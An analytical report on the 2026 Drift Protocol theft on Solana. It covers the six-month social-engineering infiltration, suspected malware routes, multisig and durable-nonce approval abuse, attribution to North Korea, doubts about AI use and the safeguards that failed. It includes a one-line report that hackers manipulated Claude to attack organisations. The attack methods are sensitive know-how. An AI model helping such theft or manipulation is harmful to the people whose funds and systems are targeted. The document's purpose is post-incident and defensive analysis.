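The first public warning came from Mert Mumtaz, the chief executive of Helius, a company that runs infrastructure for Solana. He posted, "Not 100% fully certain yet, but it seems drift might be getting exploited." According to Rekt, he had contacted Circle, the issuer of USDC, a few minutes earlier.

Mumtaz probably posted shortly after 17:00 UTC. Rekt doesn't give the time of the post, but says that Drift's own warning followed nearly an hour later, and Protos puts that warning at 18:00 and c4lvin at about 18:10. c4lvin also records that news of the trouble was pushing down the price of Drift's own token between 17:00 and 18:00, which is consistent with this estimate. The blockchain trackers Lookonchain and PeckShield spotted the outflows at about 17:30, according to Crypto News Australia.

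Mumtaz posted about an hour after the large withdrawals. By then, an immediate halt could have saved only what was left in the vault.

In its first message, Drift told users that it was looking into unusual activity, asked them not to deposit money, and added that this was not an April Fools' joke. It then confirmed the attack and announced that it was suspending deposits and withdrawals. The complete halt, which also stopped trading and borrowing, came between 22 and 32 minutes after the first message, as Protos and c4lvin give different times for it.

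## What Drift disclosed about the infiltration of its team

On the day of the theft, Drift first blamed "a novel attack involving durable nonces" (Fortune, 2026), although Chen had described the danger more than a year earlier. In a longer explanation, Drift attributed the takeover to "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals", according to The Hacker News.

Drift said the approvals were unauthorised or misrepresented, which left open what had happened. A signer gives a misrepresented approval when they agree to one thing but sign another. An unauthorised approval is one the signer never agreed to give, for instance because someone else controlled their key.

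Drift was also careful about what it ruled out. It denied any flaw in its programs, and the blockchain record supports that denial. Otherwise, it said only that it had no evidence of compromised seed phrases. Malicious software on a signer's computer may not need the seed phrase, so this did not rule out hacked devices, which Drift began to discuss a few days later.

By 2 April the company had also removed a compromised wallet from the multisig, according to *$280M Drift Protocol Hack Mirrors $1.5B Bybit Breach* (Gill, 2026). Drift later used the plural "wallets", which fits better with an attack that needed two approvals.

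### Six months of meetings

Drift published a much fuller account that weekend. SolanaFloor's *Six-Month DPRK Plot Behind Drift’s $285M Exploit Shocks Crypto Community* (2026) dates it to 5 April, though it may still have been 4 April in the Americas, because U.Today's *'Terrifying': Solana Founder Reacts to One of Biggest DeFi Hacks in History* (2026) was already reporting reactions at 6:47 a.m. on the 5th.

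In that account, Drift (2026) traced the attack to a major crypto conference in autumn 2025. Some of Drift's contributors, its term for people who work on the exchange, were approached by people posing as a quantitative trading firm. Such firms trade using mathematical models, and these people said they wanted to connect their business to Drift. They had the technical knowledge to be believable and professional backgrounds that Drift described as verifiable. The two sides set up a group on the messaging app Telegram and spent months discussing trading strategies.

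Over the next six months, members of the supposed firm sought out particular Drift contributors at several more conferences, in several countries. From December to January, they set up a vault (a pool of money that a manager trades according to a stated strategy) on Drift. They filled in a form about their strategy, held working sessions with several contributors and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. The conversations and face-to-face meetings continued through February and March. During this time, the group shared links to projects, tools and apps it claimed to be building. Sharing such links is normal for trading firms.

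The deposit was a good disguise and may have cost the group very little. It was about a third of one percent of what the attackers later took, and depositors can normally withdraw their money, though Drift did not say whether the group had done so before 1 April. The vault also gave the group an ordinary reason to send software to Drift's contributors.

The infiltration took an unusual amount of effort. Tay, an investigator whom Drift thanked for helping to identify the group, had expected something more like a fake job offer. "I was very wrong", Tay wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo (2026).

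Drift said the people who turned up in person were not North Korean, although it suspected a North Korean group of running the operation. Michael Barnhart, who leads research on state-backed hackers at the security company DTEX, said in The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026) that there were three front men and that investigators thought two of them had not realised what they were part of. He compared the pair to the two women who killed the North Korean leader's half-brother with a nerve agent in 2017, believing they were on a prank show.

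Barnhart thought the other front man had probably infected Drift on purpose, because he wiped his Telegram accounts afterwards. That is fairly weak evidence, since an innocent man who learned he had helped with a $295 million theft might also panic and delete everything. Drift's version is more incriminating. It said the group's chats disappeared "right as the exploit happened", and the first public warning came only about an hour after the large withdrawals. If Drift has the timing right, whoever deleted the chats probably knew about the theft in advance. But that could have been one of the hackers, using an account that a front man had handed over.

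Outsiders cannot check much of this story because Drift did not name the firm, the vault or the conferences, and Barnhart relied on people close to Drift's investigation. Drift also had a stake in how the story came across, since users may more readily forgive a team deceived by trained spies for six months than one that carelessly clicked a link. But Drift named several outside investigators who had helped it, and Tay publicly urged everyone in crypto to read the account. The central story of the fake firm is probably true.

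### Suspected routes into contributors' devices

After the theft, Drift reviewed the devices, accounts and messages that it knew the attack had affected, and concluded that the trading group was the likely way in. It described two contributors whose devices the group may have compromised.

One team member had cloned a code repository, copying its files onto their own computer. The group had presented it as a way to set up its vault's website. Drift suggested that the code might have exploited a known flaw in the code editors VSCode and Cursor, which security researchers had been warning about from December to February. Opening a file or folder was enough to run hidden code on the computer, without a warning or any further clicks.

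The group persuaded the other contributor to download what it called its wallet app, through TestFlight, Apple's service for sharing test versions of apps. Drift did not explain what the app did once installed. Apple normally keeps apps separate, so a malicious app could not automatically read the keys in a different wallet. The app might have asked the user to approve something, or exploited another flaw.

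Drift presented these findings as preliminary, and the examination of the hardware was still under way. It said there "may have been three attack vectors", but the third on its list, the code-editor flaw, is a possible explanation of how the repository worked, not a separate way in.

Much of this caution disappeared when other people retold the story:

- Gizmodo reported three possible routes to a "private key compromise", which Drift had not claimed. It also described the third as a separate route that law enforcement was still reviewing.
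- U.Today put the flaw in the repository instead of the editing software.
- Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol: Incident Report* (2026), from an organisation that offers a crypto alternative to insurance, stated as fact that the attackers had compromised at least two devices and used them to obtain the approvals. It also put the signing months before the theft, when the approvals that the attackers used were probably less than a week old.
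- The Record called Drift's account a "full post-mortem", which is a generous description of a document that left the method of entry open.

### What Mandiant's review added

In its April account, Drift explained that Mandiant, which Google owns, had not yet formally blamed anyone, because that would require "completed device forensics".

PYMNTS's *Drift Issues Bounty on $295 Million Stolen in DeFi Hack* (2026) dates Drift's recovery plan to 5 May. In the plan, Drift announced that Mandiant had confirmed a North Korean group's involvement. Drift also called durable nonces central to the attack, but did not mention the repository or the app again.

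In a one-paragraph section of its 3 June update, headed "Forensic review", Drift named the group that Mandiant held responsible and said that the group's methods matched both earlier North Korean operations and "operational telemetry recovered during the review". Telemetry usually means automatic records of a system's activity. Drift didn't say which system these came from, but the phrase suggests that some traces survived the attackers' attempt to clean up.

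The paragraph contained nothing about how the attackers got in or how they obtained the signatures. Drift had said in April that Mandiant needed to finish examining the devices before it could formally name a culprit. Mandiant had now named one, which implies that the examination was complete, or nearly so. By June, then, Drift probably knew more about the suspected routes than it had in April and chose not to publish it.

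There are legitimate reasons for that choice. Drift had said in April that it was keeping some details general to protect the investigation. It may also have had legal reasons to say little, because Ariel Givner, a crypto lawyer, had publicly suggested that the company was guilty of civil negligence.

### Tricked signers or compromised devices

Drift has never said whether the attackers obtained the two approvals by sending Council members a request that looked routine, or by taking over the members' devices and producing or altering the approvals there.

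Most early outside commentators thought the attackers had tricked the signers. Deddy Lavid, chief executive of the security firm Cyvers, said the attackers had manipulated legitimate signers with convincing messages or interfaces, according to DL News' *North Korea behind $286m Drift Protocol hack, investigators say*. Gill quotes Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, as saying that the signers "may have believed they were signing a legitimate operation". BlockSec also thought the signers had been misled, while PeckShield blamed stolen keys. All four commented before Drift disclosed the suspected infections.

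CoinGape's *Drift Hack Update* (2026), a weaker source, reports that Drift also "emphasized that all multi-sig signers used cold wallets". A cold wallet keeps its private key offline, often on a small separate device that signs a transaction only after the owner approves it on the device. The remark does not appear in the main text of Drift's April account, so CoinGape may have taken it from a separate post.

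The table sets out what each of Drift's statements suggests.

| Date | What Drift said | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 April | The attackers probably used social engineering | Trickery, though persuading someone to install malicious software is also social engineering |
| 1–2 April | It had no evidence of compromised seed phrases | Trickery, weakly |
| 5 April | Two contributors may have installed or opened malicious software | Compromised devices |
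| 5 April | The group's "malicious software" vanished as the theft happened | Compromised devices, unless this means only that the group took its files offline |
| 5 April | It had removed "compromised wallets" from the multisig | Compromised devices, weakly, since Drift might also use this term for a wallet whose owner signed by mistake |
| Early April | All signers used cold wallets (reported by CoinGape) | Trickery, because the owner has to approve each signature |
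| 3 June | Mandiant recovered "operational telemetry" | Compromised devices, weakly |

The two explanations in these statements can both be true. Malicious software can leave a person with a cold wallet unable to see what they are signing or how many times they have signed, as Chen warned. It can't copy the key, but it can change the transaction that the computer sends to the wallet.

Suppose a Council member uses an infected computer to approve a routine change to Drift's settings. The computer displays the routine change but sends the member's wallet a transaction that would hand over control of the exchange. The wallet's small screen shows a string of code that the member can't interpret, so they approve it. The computer saves the signature for the attackers and displays an error message. The member tries again, signs the real change this time, and sees it go through. The attackers have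 both compromised a device and tricked a signer, who has no reason to suspect anything.

This combination probably best explains what happened. It fits the suspected infections, the lack of evidence that seed phrases were stolen, the report about cold wallets and the use of durable nonces.

Infected computers could also explain how quickly the attackers recovered from the multisig change in late March. Four of the five addresses were new, but if Drift replaced only the one member who was leaving, the other three new addresses probably belonged to existing Council members who had switched to new keys. A computer stays infected when its owner changes keys, so the attackers could have waited for the next signature.

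Simple deception could also have worked. A change of multisig involves new addresses, test transactions and unfamiliar requests, so a malicious request is less likely to stand out. After months of meetings, the group might also have known enough about Drift's staff to make such a request convincing.

Drift never said that either of the two contributors was a signer, and this is the weakest point in the case for compromised devices. Many people assumed that they were the two Council members whose approvals the attackers used, and the matching number is suggestive. Some critics, for example, asked why Drift let people install an unvetted app on hardware connected to the multisig, according to Gizmodo. If neither contributor was a signer, the attackers may have used their computers to find out who the signers were, or to send requests from a colleague's account, and the signers' own devices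 could have been uncompromised.

Drift's later security rules don't settle the question either. On 16 April, Drift promised that future signers would use dedicated devices and check each transaction outside the main signing program. The dedicated devices would mainly protect against infection, while the extra check would also catch a misleading request. A company might sensibly adopt both measures whether or not it knew exactly what had gone wrong.

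### What Drift has not disclosed

Drift has not published an account from either of the two signers, who presumably know whether they approved anything on their wallets in the last days of March and what they thought it was. If neither signer used their wallet then, someone else must have been able to use their keys, and the report about cold wallets would be wrong or incomplete.

Several other facts are also missing:

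- The names of the Council's members. Drift had not given them in any of its incident updates by October, according to Blockworks' *Velocity Token Transparency Filing* (2026). They will probably stay private, since Drift said in April that it would share future signers' identities only on a "need-to-know" basis.
- Whether the two contributors with suspected infections were signers.
- Which of the suspected routes worked, if either did, and whether the code-editor flaw played any part.
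- What the signers' screens displayed, and which model of wallet they used.
- Mandiant's full report. As of early December 2026, neither Drift nor Mandiant appears to have published it. The Drift Foundation's update of 30 September repeated Mandiant's conclusion about who was responsible, according to The Block, and added nothing about how they got in.
- The name of the fake trading firm and the address of its vault.

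The vault's address would be especially useful because deposits on Drift were public transactions. With it, anyone could check when the group deposited its million dollars, where the money came from and whether the group ever withdrew it.

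## The evidence that North Korea was responsible and that AI was used

North Korea was very probably behind the Drift hack, but it is less clear which of its hacking groups carried it out. There is much less evidence that the attackers used artificial intelligence.

### What the tracing firms saw

Elliptic and TRM Labs both pointed to North Korea on 2 April, the day after the theft. Elliptic cited the thieves' behaviour on the blockchain, their laundering methods and "network-level indicators", which can include internet addresses. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Elliptic as writing that the theft, "if confirmed", would be the eighteenth North Korean theft it had tracked that year.

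TRM Labs gave four reasons for suspecting North Korea. The attackers funded their preparations through Tornado Cash and created CVT at 09:30 Pyongyang time. After the theft, they moved the money between blockchains in a familiar pattern, and they did it quickly and on a large scale. TRM thought all of this resembled earlier North Korean thefts, including the one from Bybit.

Anyone can use Tornado Cash, and the time of day is weak evidence. 09:30 in Pyongyang is also 09:30 in Seoul and Tokyo, and 17:30 the previous day in San Francisco. Nine office hours make up 38% of the day, so even if North Korean hackers worked only during those hours, one transaction within them would multiply the odds that they were responsible by less than three. Other steps came in the middle of the Korean night. The attackers' administrator address made its first transaction at 00:05 Pyongyang time, and they took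 over Drift at 01:05 the following night.

The laundering is better evidence, but analysts disagreed about how to interpret it. Also on 2 April, c4lvin wrote that the careful planning and deception were typical of the Lazarus Group, a common name for North Korea's best-known hackers, but that the way the money was moved was not. In earlier thefts, Lazarus had relied heavily on the Tron blockchain and on THORSwap, a service it used to convert funds into bitcoin. The Drift thieves used a wider mix of services, including Circle's own system for moving USDC between blockchains, which was risky because Circle can freeze USDC. For these reasons, c4lvin declined to name a culprit.

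TRM Labs' later findings weaken this objection. By the end of April, the company had concluded that the thieves belonged to a North Korean group other than TraderTraitor, the FBI's name for the hackers who robbed Bybit. According to TRM, the group behind the Drift theft usually holds stolen money for months or years before cashing out. A route that would be odd for TraderTraitor may therefore not be odd for this group.

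But this explanation also weakens TRM's original argument, because the resemblance to Bybit is less useful for identifying the thieves if a different group robbed Drift. TRM did correctly predict that the thieves would be patient. *The Drift Hacker Just Moved $61 Million* (Stone, 2026) reports that they left most of the money alone until they sent batches of ether to Tornado Cash in July and October. However, any thief who had $295 million and didn't urgently need to spend it might have waited.

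Blockaid also attributes the theft to North Korea-linked hackers, according to The Defiant (2026). DL News quotes Cyvers as saying that the theft "closely mirrors the Bybit hack" in the way the thieves deceived the signers. Together, these opinions are weaker evidence than they might seem, because all the firms were looking at much the same public transactions.

### The link to Radiant Capital

More specific evidence came from SEAL 911, a group of volunteers who help crypto projects during attacks. On 5 April, Drift (2026) cited the group's investigations and said with "medium-high confidence" that the attackers had also stolen $53 million from Radiant Capital, another DeFi platform, in October 2024. Mandiant had attributed that theft to a North Korean group it calls UNC4736.

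Drift gave two grounds for the link. Some of the money the attackers used to prepare and test the operation traced back to the Radiant thieves, and the false identities in the fake trading firm overlapped with ones from earlier North Korean activity.

The money is better evidence than the similarity in methods. Anyone can copy a technique after reading about it, but the attackers had to obtain the proceeds of the Radiant theft before they could spend them. They might have been the Radiant thieves, worked with them, or bought the funds from a broker who had dealt with them. A purchase through a broker becomes more likely the more times the money changed hands, and Drift didn't say how many times it did.

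Drift also did not explain how SEAL 911 traced the funds. The attackers took their first known funds from Tornado Cash, which should have hidden where the money came from. According to c4lvin, the wallet that later received the stolen assets was first funded through NEAR Intents, a service for swapping assets between blockchains. SEAL 911 may have traced the funds through one of these services or found another payment that linked directly to the Radiant thieves. Outsiders can't check, because Drift did not publish the addresses.

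Drift connected the overlapping identities to North Korean activity in general, not to the Radiant theft. They therefore help to show that North Korea was responsible, but not which group carried out the hack.

The suspected route through a code editor is weaker evidence of North Korean involvement. The Hacker News (2026) reported in a later article that North Korean hackers had been using this trick since December 2025 in a campaign called Contagious Interview, in which fake recruiters get software developers to open malicious code. But the trick was already public knowledge, and Drift only suspected that its attackers had used it.

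The face-to-face meetings don't help much in identifying the attackers. Drift said North Korean groups at this level are known to send intermediaries to meet people, whereas TRM thought such meetings might be unprecedented in the country's crypto thefts.

### UNC4736 and UNC6862

In June Drift gave the culprit a different name. It announced that Mandiant had "conclusively attributed" the attack to UNC6862, which it described as a North Korean group with "direct ties" to other state-sponsored hackers who had attacked other platforms in similar ways. The announcement did not mention UNC4736.

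Security companies and governments name hacking groups independently, so one group can have several names. UNC4736 is also known as AppleJeus, Citrine Sleet, Golden Chollima and Gleaming Pisces. The table shows the four names most common in accounts of the Drift hack.

| Name | What it refers to | Connection to Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus Group | North Korean hackers, often loosely | The most common early suspect, according to c4lvin |
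| TraderTraitor | The FBI's name for the hackers who robbed Bybit | TRM Labs thinks a different group robbed Drift |
| UNC4736 | Mandiant's label for the group it blames for the Radiant theft | Drift named it in April, citing SEAL 911 |
| UNC6862 | Another Mandiant label | Drift named it in June, citing Mandiant |

"UNC" stands for "uncategorized". Mandiant gives a UNC number to a set of intrusions that seem to be the work of the same people, before it is sure exactly who they are. Once it is confident enough, it "graduates" them to a named group. It did this with the North Korean group APT43, which it had been watching since 2018, according to iTnews' *Mandiant names APT43 group as North Korean operation*.

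This makes "conclusively attributed" to an "uncategorized" group less contradictory than it sounds. Mandiant could be certain that the hackers worked for North Korea without knowing where they fit among the country's various teams. (The word "conclusively" comes from Drift's summary, but Mandiant does not appear to have objected to it.)

UNC6862 is probably a recent label. On 23 April, *Snow Flurries* (Glab, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) described the group UNC6692 as "newly tracked". If Mandiant numbers its groups in order, it assigned the number UNC6862 later, possibly for the Drift investigation.

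TechRadar's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated video to deliver malware for macOS* points out that a new UNC number may refer to known hackers who have changed their methods or infrastructure. North Korean groups also share tools and target the same kinds of victim, which Mandiant says makes them harder to tell apart.

Still, Mandiant already had a label for the Radiant thieves and would presumably have used it if the evidence from Drift's devices had matched. Its finding therefore supports the April claim about North Korea but does not confirm the claim about UNC4736. The attackers might be the same people with new tools, or a related group that shared money with the Radiant thieves. SEAL 911 could have traced the money wrongly, though the "direct ties" that Drift mentions make this less likely.

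The size of the theft slightly suggests that a related group was responsible, rather than the hackers that the security company CrowdStrike calls Golden Chollima. CrowdStrike wrote in January that these hackers typically carry out smaller thefts at a steady pace, according to The Hacker News. The Drift theft was more than five times the size of the Radiant one. The two labels probably refer to connected groups, but nobody has published evidence that they are the same.

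### What governments have said

As of early December 2026, the FBI does not appear to have formally blamed North Korea for the Drift hack, though it has done so for other large thefts. The FBI published *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) five days after the Bybit theft. It also blamed North Korea for the theft of more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in late October 2026, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

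The FBI's silence on Drift is only weak evidence against North Korean involvement. Both of those alerts were about TraderTraitor, a group the FBI already knew well, and TRM thinks a different group robbed Drift. The FBI may also have reached a conclusion without publishing it.

The closest thing to an official accusation came from a meeting in Washington on 25 and 26 June, where American, Japanese and South Korean officials discussed thefts in which they suspected North Korea. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., S. Korea Discuss N. Korea’s Cryptocurrency Theft* (2026) puts the total at $575 million. *Trilateral Cybersecurity Meeting Targets DPRK's Illicit Funding Networks* (2026), a summary on the security news site ThreatCluster, lists $290 million from Kelp DAO and $285 million from Drift. These add up to the same total, so the three governments almost certainly included Drift. ThreatCluster describes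 the thefts as "attributed" to North Korea, but Jiji's "suspected" is probably closer to the official position because Jiji was reporting a State Department announcement.

North Korea has denied stealing cryptocurrency. It blamed "reptile media" for the reports, according to The Block's *North Korea blames 'reptile media' over reports of crypto theft* (2026), and Coinlive quotes it as calling the allegations "absurd slander". It would presumably deny the thefts whether or not it was guilty.

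### Whether the attackers used AI

In May, Bloomberg reported that the attackers appeared to have used AI to select their targets and design both of April's largest thefts. *AI-hacking threat pushes US$130bil crypto sector to the brink* (2026), The Star's reprint of the article, quotes Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst who investigates North Korean thefts for TRM. "I highly suspect that North Koreans used AI to engineer both," he said, explaining that "this is all stuff North Korea never used to do."

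More than half a dozen security researchers told Bloomberg that they judge whether hackers used AI by considering how sophisticated an attack was, what methods the attackers used and how hard the target would have been to find. They also saw the sudden rise in thefts as a sign that hackers were using AI. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers acknowledged that their judgements were inexact.

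TRM had been more cautious two weeks earlier. Its report at the end of April said only that its analysts had "begun to speculate" about a different use of AI, researching and manipulating victims. Bloomberg's article mentions no new discovery that would explain why Carlsen was more confident.

Others had already stated as fact that the hackers used AI. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists Drift among the breaches it attributes to North Korean groups' use of AI, including deepfakes. The entry is not independent evidence, because an AI system wrote its summary from a news article. The OECD also warns readers not to treat the database as its official view.

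The rise in thefts is weak evidence that AI was used in the Drift hack. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counted 207 hacks in the first half of the year, up from 83 a year earlier. Of these, 125 exploited flaws in blockchain programs, and the typical loss was about $219,000. AI may well have helped hackers find more of those flaws, but Drift's attackers instead took control of a working program by getting its signers' approval.

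Two experiments in Bloomberg's article have the same problem, because they tested whether AI could exploit programs and not whether it could win the trust of an exchange's staff over six months. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI could have carried out more than half of that year's blockchain exploits on its own. Two engineers at the investment firm a16z found that an AI trained on past DeFi hacks always spotted the weakness in a program but couldn't fully design a profitable attack.

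Carlsen's point about new behaviour is more relevant to Drift, but that behaviour has other possible explanations. TRM itself thinks the thieves were not TraderTraitor, so some of what seemed new may have been another group's way of working. The thieves also had months to prepare, and the danger of durable nonces was already known, so a skilled team could have planned the theft without AI.

AI could plausibly have helped with several parts of the operation. The members of the fake trading firm had employment histories, public credentials and professional networks, all of which take time to invent. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, found that another North Korean operation had automated this work and created at least 135 false identities. The *Joint Statement on North Korean Information Technology Workers* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that these workers also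 use AI tools to disguise who they are. The Drift attackers could have used AI to write convincing messages about trading strategies, to produce the code repository and the wallet app, or to work out which Drift settings to change.

Some North Korean hackers use AI to deceive people. TechRadar describes a group called UNC1069 that showed its victims a deepfake video of a chief executive during fake Zoom calls. But the plan against Drift worked in large part because of the months of face-to-face meetings. AI could have helped the front men prepare, but they still had to attend the meetings and keep the relationship going.

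As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published direct evidence of AI use in the Drift attack, such as a malware sample with signs of AI-written code or an AI company's records of the attackers' accounts. Such evidence exists for other attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had manipulated Claude in an attempt to break into about 30 organisations.

The Drift attackers deleted their chats and malicious software, which may have destroyed any trace of AI use. The data Mandiant recovered could still contain one. The attackers may well have used AI to write code or polish messages, as many programmers do, but no public evidence shows that the theft depended on it.

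## Why the safeguards did not stop it

On 1 April, Drift had a multisig, limits on sudden withdrawals, and a program that two security firms had audited. But two approvals were enough to take over the exchange, and whoever controlled the exchange could lift the limits.

### How Drift compared with other Solana platforms

The day after the theft, people began sharing a comparison of the multisigs at several Solana platforms. Rekt reproduces one version and attributes it to a commentator called Fabiano.

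The first three columns of the table come from that list. The last two, calculated from made-up odds, show how likely attackers would be to get enough approvals if they had a 20% or 50% chance of deceiving each signer, independently of the others.

| Platform | Approvals needed | Timelock | Attackers' chance at 20% per signer | Attackers' chance at 50% per signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter Lend | 4 of 7 | 12 hours | 3% | 50% |
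| Kamino | 5 of 10 | 12 hours | 3% | 62% |
| Solstice | 3 of 5 | 1 day | 6% | 50% |
| Loopscale | 3 of 5 | Not listed | 6% | 50% |
| Exponent | 2 of 3 | Not listed | 10% | 50% |
| Drift | 2 of 5 | None | 26% | 81% |

Drift was the only platform on the list whose multisig needed approval from fewer than half of its signers. That multisig would have been about eight times as likely to fail as Jupiter Lend's against attackers who fool one signer in five, but the gap is much smaller against attackers who fool half. A team that spends six months on its targets may be that good, and against such a team a timelock probably matters more than the number of approvals required.

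Real signers are not independent either. They often use the same software and trust the same colleagues, so a trick that works on one is more likely to work on the next. A high threshold therefore gives less than the protection shown in the 20% column.

The transactions described earlier confirm only the Drift entry in Fabiano's list. "Not listed" could mean that a platform had no timelock or that Fabiano didn't find one. The list also omits what each multisig controlled, and a 12-hour delay is of little use if another key can change the oracles immediately. Still, if the list is right, at least three comparable platforms had a delay, so Drift could have adopted an existing safeguard.

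Drift's own settings may have been stronger before the multisig change in March. Rekt and Gizmodo both report this, but neither cites a transaction that would prove it.

### What the auditors examined

Trail of Bits, an American security firm, audited Drift from 7 November to 2 December 2022. According to Drift's documentation page *Audits*, the firm found no high-severity flaws. Trail of Bits lists 20 findings: one of medium severity, 15 informational and four of undetermined severity.

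One of the informational findings is titled "Spot market access controls are incomplete". Complete access controls would not have stopped the attackers from creating a spot market for CVT, because these controls keep out people who are not the administrator, and the attackers already had the administrator's powers.

Two auditors from the security firm Neodyme examined the program between February and April 2024. Their report, *Security Audit* (Slusallek and Lambertz, 2024), called its security excellent and listed ten findings, one of them critical. Drift's users paid a one-cent fee to the outsiders who processed their orders, and an attacker could make the program charge that fee twice. An attacker who opened 32 orders from an account holding 33 cents could make 31 cents and leave the exchange with the debt. The auditors estimated that an attacker could steal around $250,000 a day by automating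 this.

Drift fixed the flaw by cutting the fee. A thief taking $250,000 a day would have needed more than three years to steal what the April attackers took in one evening.

The Neodyme audit covered administrative powers. Its scope included "the authority structure", and the report lists creating spot markets among the commands reserved for the administrator. The auditors also found that the administrator could assign almost any account as a market's oracle, because the program barely checked the account. They rated the finding informational, with "very limited impact", since only the administrator could do this. Two years later, the attackers used this power to give CVT its false price.

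The auditors recommended checking that each oracle account belonged to the right provider, and Drift wrote a fix. The check would not have stopped the attackers, because their feed was a real Switchboard feed that reported a false price.

Rekt concluded that someone had "looked directly at this door, decided it was fine, and moved on". That is partly fair. Neodyme had agreed to review the design as well as the code, but it treated the administrator as trustworthy, and its report does not discuss how many people held the admin key or how quickly they could use it. However, the multisig that the attackers took over did not exist until March 2026, 21 months after Neodyme last updated its report.

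Other reviews are even less informative. c4lvin lists a 2023 OtterSec audit in Drift's record, but Drift's page shows that OtterSec reviewed an add-on for the MetaMask wallet, not the exchange. Blockaid mentions a passing grade from a company called ClawSecure in February 2026, but that grade also came before the new multisig.

Sound code did not prevent the hack because the program was designed to carry out its administrator's commands. It checked that each command came from the right address, and all of them did. c4lvin points out that the commands for creating markets and changing limits worked exactly as the auditors had verified.

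But c4lvin also criticises the design, which let an administrator set a price source, maximise a token's collateral weight and lift the withdrawal limits in a single transaction. Slusallek and Lambertz describe a cap Drift had put on how much of the exchange's own stake in the Insurance Fund certain signers could transfer in a given period. Drift does not seem to have put a similar limit on new collateral, where the possible losses were far larger.

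### A timelock and the cost of delay

A timelock would have prevented the attackers from taking over the way they did, and forced them to leave their approved proposal in public view until the delay ended. c4lvin recommends a delay of at least 48 hours. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests 24, 48 or 72 hours.

The delay would have helped only if somebody noticed the proposal. Outsiders raised the alarm on 1 April because they saw huge sums leaving the vault, but a pending proposal moves no money. The attackers' first nonce accounts had been public for nine days, and nobody is known to have reacted. Drift would have needed an alert on its own multisig, and the other three signers would have needed a way to cancel the proposal.

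Where a platform puts the delay also matters. A timelock in the multisig would have delayed only the takeover, because the administrator would then have been the attackers' own address, which had no timelock. A delay in Drift's program would have applied to any administrator, so the attackers would have had to wait again before listing CVT. c4lvin's proposal covers both the takeover and the listing.

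A delay can be dangerous in an emergency. In May 2022 a bug in Drift let some users withdraw too much. Drift (2022) explained that it could not stop withdrawals separately, so the developers paused the whole exchange. On 18 May someone published code that used the bug to drain the entire vault in one transaction, and the developers had a working patch three days later. If they had needed to wait 48 hours to pause the exchange, users could have kept withdrawing too much for two more days. Even without that delay, Drift had to find $14.5 million to cover the shortfall.

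Platforms can avoid most of this problem by letting a few people stop things immediately but making everyone wait before loosening a limit. Replacing a compromised admin key is harder, because it is urgent and looks the same to the program as a takeover. In that case, the platform could pause first and change the key after the delay. Users would be unable to trade or withdraw in the meantime, which is costly for anyone with an open leveraged position, but much less costly than losing the vault. (Velocity now has a timelock on some administrative powers, according to Blockworks.)

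### More approvals and independent checks

A 3-of-5 threshold would have blocked the takeover only if the attackers had failed to get a third approval. They set up nonce accounts for two Council members, but that may be because they only needed two. Seeking a third approval would at least have taken more time and given one more person a chance to become suspicious.

Crowell & Moring recommend requiring a majority of signers, such as 3-of-5 or 4-of-7. Blockaid says teams resist this because signers travel, sleep and live in different time zones, so a decision can wait hours or days for the last signature. Blockaid assumes that Drift chose 2-of-5 so it could act quickly, which is plausible, but Drift does not appear to have explained its choice.

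Independent checking would have worked at an earlier step, when the attackers were collecting approvals. If either signer had read the transaction on a separate, clean computer, they could have seen that it would give control of Drift to an unknown address. c4lvin argues that even signers who keep their keys offline need this kind of check. It would not help if thieves had copied a signer's key and could sign without the signer.

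An automatic co-signer could help even then. Blockaid sells one that simulates each transaction and refuses to sign if the result would break the platform's rules. If Drift had required the co-signer's approval and banned transfers of control to unapproved addresses, the takeover would probably have failed unless the attackers had also deceived people into using the co-signer's emergency override.

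Blockaid also claims that a rule against risky new markets would have blocked the CVT market even if the attackers had already compromised the admin key. This is doubtful because the co-signer checks what the multisig does, and the attackers created the market from their own address after the multisig had lost control.

### A ban on durable nonces

Without durable nonces, the attackers could not have stored the two approvals until they were ready. BlockSec recommends approvals that expire or that signers can revoke. Drift's change of multisig in March had a similar effect by accident, but the attackers recovered within days.

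A ban would not have stopped attackers who could get both approvals within about 90 seconds, perhaps by controlling two members' computers. Attackers could also still have submitted the first approval openly and hoped that nobody looked at it.

Drift could have done without durable nonces fairly easily. Squads can record each approval in a separate transaction, so members in Tokyo and New York can approve the same proposal hours apart without one. Giving up durable nonces would mainly hurt signers who keep their keys on offline machines and need more than a minute or two to move a transaction back and forth.

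### Caps and automatic halts

A cap on new collateral would not have prevented the takeover, but it could have made it much less profitable. c4lvin suggests that the program itself should limit the weight of newly listed assets. If the program had also capped borrowing against any new asset at $1 million in the asset's first week, the attackers' 500 million CVT would have let them borrow $1 million instead of $500 million.

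The attackers would probably have looked for a way around the cap. Slusallek and Lambertz describe a command that changes the oracle of an existing market. With it, the attackers could have given a false price to a token that Drift already accepted and then deposited that token, so a cap would have to cover oracle changes too. The Council also approved program upgrades, according to Blockworks. If the same two approvals were enough for an upgrade, the attackers could have installed a version without any caps.

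Automatic halts have a similar weakness. Drift already limited sudden withdrawals, but the attackers raised the limits before they took anything. c4lvin wants monitoring software that pauses the exchange when it detects suspicious administrative changes. The software would have had to act quickly, because the first large withdrawal came 50 seconds after the takeover, and the attackers took $232 million in the next 10 seconds. It would also have needed a pause that the administrator could not lift.

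QuillAudits, which sells monitoring, argues that its system would have flagged the change of multisig and the new nonce accounts. Drift had decided on the multisig change itself, so it would have learned nothing from that alert. An alert about the nonce accounts would have been more useful, because Drift could have asked the two members about them nine days before the theft.

A halt also has to block every way of taking money out. Slusallek and Lambertz found that while withdrawals were paused, users could still extract money with flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within one transaction. Drift wrote a fix. The only finding Trail of Bits rated medium in 2022 was about "inconsistent and incomplete exchange status checks", which seems to be the same part of the program.

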